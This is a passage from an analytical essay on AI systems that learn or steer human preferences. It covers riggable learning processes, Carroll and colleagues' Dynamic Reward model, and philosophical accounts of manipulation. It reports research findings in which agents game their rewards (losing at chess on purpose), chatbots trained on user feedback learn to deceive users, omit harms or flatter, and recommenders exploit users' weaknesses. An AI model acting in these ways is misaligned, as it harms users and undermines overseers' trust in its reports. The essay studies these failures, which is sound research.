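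The rule "Explain until the person understands, then record the answer" has the same flaw if the AI decides when the person has understood. Suppose that each new explanation has an even chance of leaving the person in favour of free copying, whatever they thought before. An AI that may stop after the first, second or third explanation can record the easy answer, support for free copying, 7 times out of 8.

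### Losing at chess on purpose

The paper uses chess to show that an agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. This reverses which reward function follows each toss result, but the chance of ending up with the reward for a white win is still 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent gains from the swap because it is then rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

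Something similar could happen with briefings. If half of the respondents live where the law already allows free copying and half live where it requires licences, one briefing might leave people content with the law they have, and another might leave them wanting the opposite. The system has to pick one briefing for everybody before it learns where anyone lives. Both produce 50% support for free copying, but the first leaves the system with nothing to do because everyone already has the law they want. As with the balanced text on nanotechnology, the overall average would not show the difference.

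Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a partial converse holds. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one that gives the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history. This may require a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always enough.

The converse is weaker than it sounds, because the new process may learn a strange reward function. When the parents answer independently, the construction treats 3/2 of the banker reward function minus 1/2 of the doctor reward function as correct if both would answer "banker", and half of each if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother has to average these two, which gives exactly the banker reward function. But neither parent ever suggested that being a doctor should count against anyone.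 Both processes also have the same average reward function and therefore lead to the same best behaviour, so rewriting the chess example in this form would still leave the agent losing on purpose.

A commenter on the post objected that these properties don't protect the person doing the teaching. An agent could be certain from the start that its reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. It would have nothing left to learn, and so nothing to rig, but it would have a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. I think the objection shows that "uninfluenceable" doesn't mean "safe". The definition covers a system's influence on which goal it adopts, but not its influence on people as it pursues a goal it already has.

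### Fixing the target with a counterfactual

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to maximise whatever reward somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself, and so set its own goal. If the instruction refers instead to what somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched the AI on, the AI can still write a note, but that won't change its goal.

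In general, the designer fixes a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the system would have learned by following that policy. For briefings, the target could be the answer each person would have given after reading a standard text. An AI could then use the family briefing any number of times without changing the target.

The paper tests this remedy in a simulated world of twelve squares. An agent can walk north to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and splits its goal evenly between the two careers if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say. Both learned by trial and error, over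 1,000 runs for each set-up. The last column shows each agent's score by the mother's answer, which the paper stipulates to be correct.

| What the parents would say | Agent | What it learned to do | Score by its own process | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Standard | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the money at once | 9.9 | 9.9 |
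| Both "doctor" | Standard | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Standard | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Asks the mother | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Both | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second case, which is the most worrying, the standard agent has enough information to predict the answer "doctor", and it scores higher by its own process because it never asks. In the first case, it makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, since only an answer it has heard can settle its goal.

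These results illustrate the mathematics but provide little evidence about how well the remedy would work with people, because the example assumes that the mother is right, and deciding whose answer is right is the hard part. With briefings, somebody has to choose the standard text, or choose to have none, and that choice then determines which answers count as right, as the mother does in the example. The AI would also have to predict answers that people never gave.

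Another drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. For a future as unfamiliar as one with digital minds, they would have to commit to the standard briefing before anyone has discovered its flaws.

### A system with nothing to gain

Even a perfect remedy of this kind would remove only the system's incentive to steer, and would not address how its briefings affect people.

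Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an "indifferent" agent, which is compensated whenever its goal changes, so that it neither gains nor loses by the change. A simple version for the copying example would add 9 points whenever people choose licensing, making both answers, and therefore both briefings, worth 10. The system would no longer have a reason to use the family briefing, but it would have no reason to avoid it either. If the developer had also put a tiny reward on brevity and the family briefing were a few words shorter, the system would use it every time, and 80% of people would still choose free copying.

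People can also steer answers on an algorithm's behalf. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Its algorithms assume that people choose by some standard, such as the total reward in a sequence of actions or how far each sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. Researchers usually look for the assumption that fits people best. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tests ways to make people fit the assumption, by showing them the relevant calculations, training them to apply the standard, or rewording the question. The calculations and the training brought choices close to whichever of these two standards the researchers were aiming for. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some cases.

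The algorithm didn't choose any of these interventions, so it could not have learned to use them for its own gain. The researchers meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, which makes sense in a task with fixed rewards. It's much less clear what would stay fixed if someone changed how people express their views on copying minds.

A system can also have an incentive to steer people's answers without being able to do so. Extra information barely changed the trout anglers' answers, so a system that stood to gain from steering them would have had little success. Inspecting a system's reward can show whether it gains from a particular answer, but finding out whether its briefings change answers requires comparing what people say after different briefings. Having a separate system write the explanation removes a motive for steering, but the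 explanation may still influence answers.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers train most chatbots beforehand on a fixed signal, such as user approval, rather than having them work out a reward function during a conversation. This makes them more like the agent that counts smiles than the child with two parents. The question is then whether training on people's reactions teaches a system to influence those reactions.

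A simulation shows why steering could benefit a learning system. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) modelled a recommender that picks one video a day and earns a reward if the user watches it to the end. The chance of this depends on how well the video suits the user's preferences and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit depends only on the fit with their preferences. A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points per video worse off than if they had done something else. One that picked the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. A recommender that started out knowing only people's preferences became worse for them over time, as it learned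 their weaknesses too.

The simulation separates preferences from weaknesses by design, so it can't show that real systems find such weaknesses on their own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training, and before this retraining it behaved acceptably in nearly all of their scenarios.

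One scenario closely resembles a briefing. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It gained from this because Williams and colleagues had given users who went ahead a pleasant first experience, which could raise their later ratings. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but the chatbot still learned selective omission from the ratings alone, without being taught it.

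The researchers also varied how many users were "gameable", meaning a chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful means. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and treat the others properly, even when only 2% were gameable. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent this in the therapy scenario, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In another, where the chatbot had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

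In that experiment, the chatbot could identify the gameable users from cues in the conversation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model usually can't tell what each user wants. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In the method's standard pool of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

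The original model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training pool, and did not change when the pool had none. The models still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but they sided more often with everybody, including people who had asked for honesty. The rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who had asked for honesty and 13 points for those who hadn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in the 2024 experiment, and sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

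This can happen even when the developer doesn't directly reward flattery. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reaction with a general rating of the conversation, from a model that had no access to the user's private goal and no instructions about agreement. Most of the effect remained, probably because the rating still reflected how pleased the user seemed. Of the six usable empathetic models released by other developers, five also sided more often than the models they were built from with posters who were at fault and wanted honesty. This comparison is weaker evidence because those models differ from their originals in many ways, and because the researchers made an advance prediction about two of them that held for only one.

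If the result carries over, an explainer trained on ratings could learn to reassure everyone about life without work because a minority of users reward reassurance. A user who asked for the drawbacks might get the same reassurance. An explainer that can recognise its users might be more selective about whom it reassures. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised systems but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards commercially or politically useful preferences while appearing to serve the ones they had.

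The users in these training experiments were all simulated, and the researchers mostly measured the models' behaviour. But companies also train on real users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgements, but Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. In week-long trials, seven of the eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, and depth of engagement rose by up to 19.4%. The trials measured how much people used the characters, not whether their opinions changed.

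## Which judgment should count, the one before the explanation or the one after?

An explanation can change what people think about copying digital minds even if nobody gains from the change. The learner must then decide which of a person's judgments to act on. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with a well-off person, X, and three statements about being poor:

1. If X were poor, X would put spending ahead of saving.
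2. X now believes that, if poor, they would put saving ahead of spending.
3. X now believes that, if poor, they would ask their personal accountant for a plan suited to poor people.

Armstrong discards the third because it rests on a factual mistake: poor people don't have personal accountants.

The preferences X would have if poor may look genuine, but X doesn't hold them now and may never hold them. They also depend on how X becomes poor. Medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and one bad investment could each leave X with different priorities, and an AI that had to satisfy X's preferences when poor could influence which of these happened. The view X would form of free copying after learning about it has the same problem, because it depends on the briefing.

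X holds the second view now, so the AI can record it without first changing X. But this view is a forecast about an unfamiliar situation and may be wrong. An AI that acted on it could leave a poor X bound by rules that a rich X had chosen. Armstrong doesn't choose between the two judgments. He wants his method to reach an acceptable outcome whichever one it follows, and he would avoid morally ambiguous situations, such as a world of very lossy "uploads", digital copies of people that resemble the originals but aren't identical.

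### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into mathematics. Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* has five parts:

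⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

*S* is the set of world states, and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The transition function *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current states and the AI's action, so an action can change both.

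People in one cognitive state can also evaluate what happens to them in another. A sober person can object to being sold a car while drunk. The model therefore doesn't determine which evaluation counts, and a designer has to add a rule for scoring a whole course of events.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his unpersuaded state. Unpersuaded Bob gives −100 to each step with conspiracy theories and 10 to each step without them. Believing Bob gives 100 and −100. If Bob starts out unpersuaded, ten steps produce these totals:

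| Who does the scoring | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Unpersuaded Bob throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Believing Bob throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

If each step is scored by Bob's state at that moment, persuading him loses the AI 100 on the first step and gains it 900 over the other nine. Over two steps, persuading him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but over three steps, persuading him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this way of scoring.

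Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out unpersuaded. But if he already believed the theories when the developer measured his preferences, the AI would keep showing them to him, and would win him back if he ever had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because if he still believed the theories, he would ask for more of them.

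One could defend the first method by saying that Bob is better off as a believer if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up the scores of different selves as if they used the same scale. If unpersuaded Bob knew how the AI would use his score, he could report −10,000 to stop it. Believing Bob could then report 100,000, and the escalation could continue without end.

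They also tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to persuade Bob, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

Some participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral judgments change across sessions, relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They might have stopped considering all the information, which would be a reason to use their earlier judgments, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to use the later ones. The change in their answers doesn't show which happened. A learner with answers from before and after a briefing faces the same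 difficulty.

### Eight rules, and what goes wrong

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock that state in, or make the person miserable |
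| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each step without the AI | Gives the AI no credit for improving on that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how it develops | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
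| Privileged reward | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. In Bob's case it favours persuasion after a single step, because a persuaded Bob rates that step 100, while an unpersuaded Bob would rate a step without persuasion only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to standard RLHF, because people in RLHF judge a response only after reading it.

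Initial reward has a less obvious flaw. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because it serves the preferences he had before he started.

The last rule is the most cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

*EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(*π*_noop) for every θ in Θ

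Here *π* is the AI's policy, *π*_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and *EU*_θ is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect to assign. Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that cannot be improved for one θ without becoming worse for another. Under this rule, the AI leaves Bob alone but also doesn't get Diana off the couch.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or make disputable decisions about which influence is acceptable. Their simple, invented examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

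### When there was no view before

Bob had an opinion before the AI influenced him, but many people asked about the free copying of digital minds have none. The model still requires a reward function for them. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning technique would output for that person in their current state. Such a technique can output numbers even for someone who has never thought about the question.

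Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption behind these techniques, which is that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *E*[*U*(*c*)]). Here *E*[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected value to the person, and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options, free copying and licensing, the odds of choosing free copying are

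exp(*β* × (*U*_free − *U*_licensing))

People with no view might answer at random, which makes the odds 1. If the learner assumes that *β* is above zero, it must infer that the two options are worth the same to them, and so it records their lack of a view as indifference.

Indifference is a view, so being indifferent is different from having no view. Suppose that every licence comes with a month of free hardware. Someone who was exactly indifferent, and who likes free hardware, should now favour licensing. Someone with no view could easily remain undecided, because free hardware has no bearing on whether a copy is a new person. Standard decision theory can't represent this second person because, as Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) note in *Expecting the Unexpected*, it assumes that for any two outcomes a person either prefers one or is indifferent.

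Recording "no view" as indifference also removes the protection that initial reward gave Bob. If the person's initial score for both policies is zero, the rule allows either briefing and whatever policy follows from it.

The learner could instead count only the later judgment. But if the AI also picks the briefing, it can use that choice to steer what is learned, which makes the learning process riggable.

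Recording a range would be more honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, if the present law is set at 0, a person might come to value free copying at anything from −1 to 1, and licensing in the same range. But if the AI must satisfy every value in the range, as ParetoUD would require, it can recommend neither policy. The present law then stays in force, even though the person didn't choose it either.

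The view a person would have formed without the AI isn't a neutral baseline, because a film or another company's chatbot might have shaped it instead. Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to define, and recommend extra caution about influence in those cases.

Appealing to people's true preferences doesn't help either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which discusses the Dynamic Reward model, counts an AI as misaligned if it earns rewards for acting against those preferences. That works for Bob if his true preference is the one he had before he was persuaded. But someone with no view on copying may have no true preference for an AI to violate, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a person's "true reward function" even if it existed.

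Having no view about copying therefore can't serve as a baseline the way Bob's view does. But a person with no view may still care how they learn about it. They might want to hear from both sides, or not to hear from a company that sells copies. A learner can ask about these wishes before the briefing. The Dynamic Reward model can represent them only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can evaluate a change from one reward function to another. This would give the earlier self a say in how its opinion is formed, though not in what that opinion should be.

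### Lives that nobody can judge in advance

Some philosophers doubt that descriptions can inform people about every kind of life, so the later judgment may not be the better informed one, even after a good briefing. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. The vampires you know all recommend it, but they say you have to become one to understand why.

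Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about most. Her real-life example is having a child. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, breaks her argument into steps. To choose rationally, you estimate how valuable each outcome would be and how likely it is. Part of an outcome's value lies in what it would be like to live it, and to judge that part, you have to imagine living it. You can't do that if you have never had an experience of that kind, and, as Paul puts it, "mere descriptions don't suffice".

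Her own solution is to choose according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like. It has found little support. Critics ask why, if the unknown quality of the life can outweigh its other known benefits, it can't also outweigh the value of discovery. The solution also doesn't help you choose between two transformative options.

Dougherty and colleagues argue that you can judge an experience's value without knowing what it is like. They imagine that thousands of people have entered a Mystery Closet at a funfair, and that every one of them greatly valued the experience. You would then have good reason to go in too, even with no idea of what it is like. Most people have never been tortured, but they can still judge that it would be bad. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Even a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so her argument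 would imply that nobody could rationally decide whether to accept one.

Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination could picture parenthood by scaling up from babysitting. Villiger cites a meta-analysis that found people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding is an important challenge to Paul, but it concerns experiences that some people had already had.

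Paul replies that people who rely on testimony aren't choosing based on what the life would be like for *them*. Sarah Moss adds a problem about statistics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with invented figures. Suppose 50% of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline an epidural can't simply apply the 50% figure to herself.

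These replies to Paul are much weaker for life as a digital mind, because the Mystery Closet is convincing only if people have been inside, and no human has lived as a digital copy and reported back. If copies did exist and said they were happy, the life might be good, or the copying might have changed what they wanted. Paul has the same worry about vampires, whose desires Dracula's bite may have twisted. An AI that recommended digital life from its own experience would raise a similar worry, and it may not have experiences at all.

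A briefing about digital life can tell readers that a copy would wake with all their memories, but it doesn't show them what waking up as a copy is like. It can still change what they care about. The encyclopedia's possible cases of transformation include religious conversion and encounters with art, and a moving story about a copied mind could work in a similar way. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, a reply to Paul, emphasises that people can educate their ability to imagine things from the inside. But nobody can yet check what they imagine about digital life against the actual experience, so a story might make people more confident without making them more accurate. It could change their preferences, as a transformative experience does, without giving them the knowledge that such an experience brings.

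How much this matters depends on the question. "Would you like to live as a digital mind?" is about an experience, so neither a first reaction nor a view formed after a briefing deserves much confidence. Questions about life without necessary work are less of a problem, because many people have lived parts of it. Whether digital minds should be free to copy themselves depends largely on issues of voting, hardware and rights that a briefing can explain, but also on what life would be like for the copies, which it can't show.

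The later judgment deserves more weight where the briefing has corrected a mistake, such as X's belief about the accountant. The choice is harder where the briefing has changed what people care about. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting the values of a person's past, present and future selves and adding them up. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like a stranger, and that the selves' values may not be measurable on a common scale. If someone had no view before the briefing, there is no earlier judgment to include in the sum, so the result depends entirely on the self that the briefing produced.

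Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because preferences shift with time and context, a general-purpose AI should follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated, instead of matching anyone's preferences at a particular moment. For an AI that explains unfamiliar futures, this means asking whether it taught people properly before asking which of their judgments to use.

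## What separates manipulation from education?

To judge whether an AI taught people properly, we need some idea of what counts as manipulation. Armstrong came to doubt that anyone can usefully define manipulation without first settling much of what people value. He had once assumed, as most people do, that someone could say, at least in principle, where explanation ends and manipulation begins.

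### Armstrong's argument

An AI may need people to do something for it, or its goal may include how people feel. Even a friendly AI would prefer people to be happy. So almost any AI that isn't completely indifferent to what people do has a reason to influence them, and we can't identify manipulative AIs by looking for that reason.

Honest and dishonest explainers both simplify, leave things out, choose an order and emphasise some points over others, so looking at an AI's methods doesn't settle whether it is educating or manipulating people. Requiring the truth doesn't settle the question either, since accurate explanations can also mislead.

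Armstrong concludes that the only remaining difference between manipulation and education is whether people understand the situation better at the end. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it encourages the AI to aim for a particular state of mind in its listeners, which is close to rewarding manipulation. Armstrong's criterion also departs from the ordinary idea of manipulation, which concerns the means someone uses rather than the result.

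The worry about rewards seems overstated. Knowing that copies could outvote everyone else is different from opposing free copying, and a teacher can want pupils to know this without caring which policy they then prefer. Still, people who learn about the votes will probably like free copying less, so an AI aiming for a particular answer could get it by choosing which facts to explain.

Armstrong doesn't think the situation is hopeless. Even without a boundary between them, extreme manipulation differs from explanation, and developers can ban certain practices. Bans would make an AI of limited ability less likely to manipulate people. An AI whose values were close to people's own would also have less need to manipulate them. Bans could cover threats and invented facts, but probably not an accurate briefing that leaves something out.

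### Exams and permitted methods

A commenter replied that this argument seems to imply that every teacher who wants a pupil to understand something is a manipulator. The commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it.

Armstrong answered that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He claimed only that we use some of our own values when we tell education from indoctrination. He added that better understanding tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of traditional practices. He mostly welcomes these changes, but they are changes in values, and he can see why other people would object.

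An exam can test whether a reader knows how fast somebody could copy a digital mind, but not whether the reader is right to think a copy is a new person, because experts dispute that. So the commenter is right about part of the briefing and Armstrong about the rest. Another commenter argued that an examiner could catch false beliefs by checking how well people predict things, but would find it much harder to catch an AI that draws people's attention to some of their competing motives and away from others. For example, someone could pass every factual test on the family briefing and still have considered the question only as a parent.

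The commenter who defended teachers also borrowed an idea from computer security, where it is usually safer to block everything except an approved list than to allow everything except a forbidden one. Defining what an explainer *may* do might likewise be easier than listing every kind of manipulation. The explainer might, for instance, choose facts by their value to the listener. Decision theorists define the value of learning *x* as

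E[max*ₐ* E(*U*(*a*) | *x*)] − max*ₐ* E(*U*(*a*))

where *a* ranges over the person's options and *U*(*a*) is how good each one is for them. The formula compares the best choice they could expect to make after learning *x* with the best they could make now. The result is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

This calculation uses the listener's current beliefs, but the explainer knows more. In the earlier two-option example, learning the true value of option 2 is worth about 0.08 by the person's own beliefs, but it actually leaves them worse off by 1/6. A rule based on the formula would therefore permit the one-sided evidence that misled them. A longer list of permitted methods could require the explainer to include the best objection, but then somebody must judge which objection is best. Armstrong thinks explanation can probably be defined, but isn't confident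 that anyone can define explanation *free of manipulation*.

A third commenter accepted that simple definitions fail but thought it very hard to show that no definition exists. There might be one too complex for people to grasp, or "manipulation" might cover several conflicting ideas. This objection fairly limits what Armstrong's argument proves, but a definition nobody can find is of little use to a developer.

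### Why the distinction feels clear

In everyday life, people seldom hesitate over what to call manipulation. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suggests this is because they picture a free choice as starting with the chooser, with no earlier cause. If someone lies about what a button does and you press it, the event seems to start with the liar's will instead of yours, so you feel manipulated. But every choice has earlier causes, including hunger, upbringing and the last thing a person read. Byrnes expects that the better an AI becomes at predicting people, the less sense the distinction will make to it. People also choose the word by whether they approve of the influence, calling it "counsel" if they do and "manipulation" if they don't.

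Byrnes looks for a definition that avoids this picture of free will. One proposal is to penalise an AI for any difference between what people want and what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But this would also penalise telling people facts, which can change what they want. Another proposal is to ask whether the AI moves people towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Byrnes considers this worth exploring, but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result.

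The proposal that best fits everyday intuition is that an AI should supply relevant information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes rejects it because he wants AI to discover and explain important, unintuitive things, and he doesn't believe anyone can do this without caring whether the listener understands. The explainer has to notice confusion and plan how to clear it up. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, this planning also affects what people want. He currently guesses that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for alignment.

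Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One objected that some cases are clear, because people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy. Another replied that quite a few people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. People who consent in this way are predicting that the change will turn out well.

Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this account, one party uses falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party incorrect beliefs, and the second party then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. This seems right for many cases. But someone who has never thought about elections among digital minds needn't hold any false beliefs about them, and whoever writes a briefing can exploit that gap in knowledge by leaving it unfilled.

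### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and trickery

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation between humans too. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reports three main proposals, following a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation, as subliminal messages do. Some define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as in certain kinds of blackmail. Others define it as trickery, like Iago's insinuations to Othello.

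Susser and colleagues develop the idea of trickery into an account of *hidden influence*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert when people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. Lying is only one form of manipulation, since someone can also exploit a person's emotions or frame true information to suggest a particular reading.

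On this account, only some of the gentle interventions known as nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is open and helps people reflect, so it isn't manipulative. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it exploits a bias people aren't aware of. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm to autonomy. In a reply, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

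For AI, the requirement of intention causes trouble, since it's unclear what an AI's intention would be. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore examine four features separately:

- *Incentive*: the system earns more reward in training if it changes what people think or do. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person.
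- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective. One version of this requires that the system could have acted otherwise, and that by its own model of the world no alternative would have served it better.
- *Covertness*: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person is worse off than they would have been without the influence.

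None of these criteria is easy to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, and it may also pick up manipulative habits without any incentive, by imitating human writing. Measuring harm requires judging how the person would have developed otherwise and which changes are bad. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to judge harm, but that definition would include a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which needs an incentive to change what students believe in order to be useful.

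### One briefing, three explainers

Suppose an AI accurately explains how digital minds could copy themselves and why many people value the freedom to have children. It leaves out the strongest objection, that a group could win elections by making copies. Imagine three explainers that do this:

- The *steering explainer* omits the objection because it earns more reward when people favour free copying.
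- The *simplifying explainer* omits it because it thinks voting rules would confuse people in a first lesson.
- The *open advocate* omits it to win support, but begins by announcing that it will argue for free copying and leave out the case against.

| Test | Steering explainer | Simplifying explainer | Open advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
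| Bypassing reason | Only if an omission can bypass reason | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Harm | Depends on whether free copying is a good policy | The same | The same |
| Better understanding at the end | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation |

Apart from the advocate's announcement, all three give readers the same text. Readers who see only the text can't tell the steering explainer from the simplifying one, although most of the accounts distinguish between them. A method Carroll and colleagues discuss for detecting agents could help. It involves changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether the system adapts. A developer could instead reward the AI for answers that favour licensing. If the AI then started omitting the strongest objection to licensing, it was probably steering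 readers all along.

The account based on bypassed reason has the most trouble with this case, because readers of the briefing weigh what they have heard and draw a sensible conclusion from it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers deliberately weakening someone's capacity to reason as well as circumventing it. This includes misrepresenting information for that purpose. The steering explainer has a hidden goal, so it fails the paper's standard for rational persuasion. Whether it also manipulates depends on whether leaving something out can misrepresent information, and it probably can. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

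All three explainers pass Armstrong's test of better understanding if we compare readers' understanding with what it was before the briefing, but fail if we compare it with that of readers given a fuller briefing. The test therefore needs a standard for how much a person should have learned.

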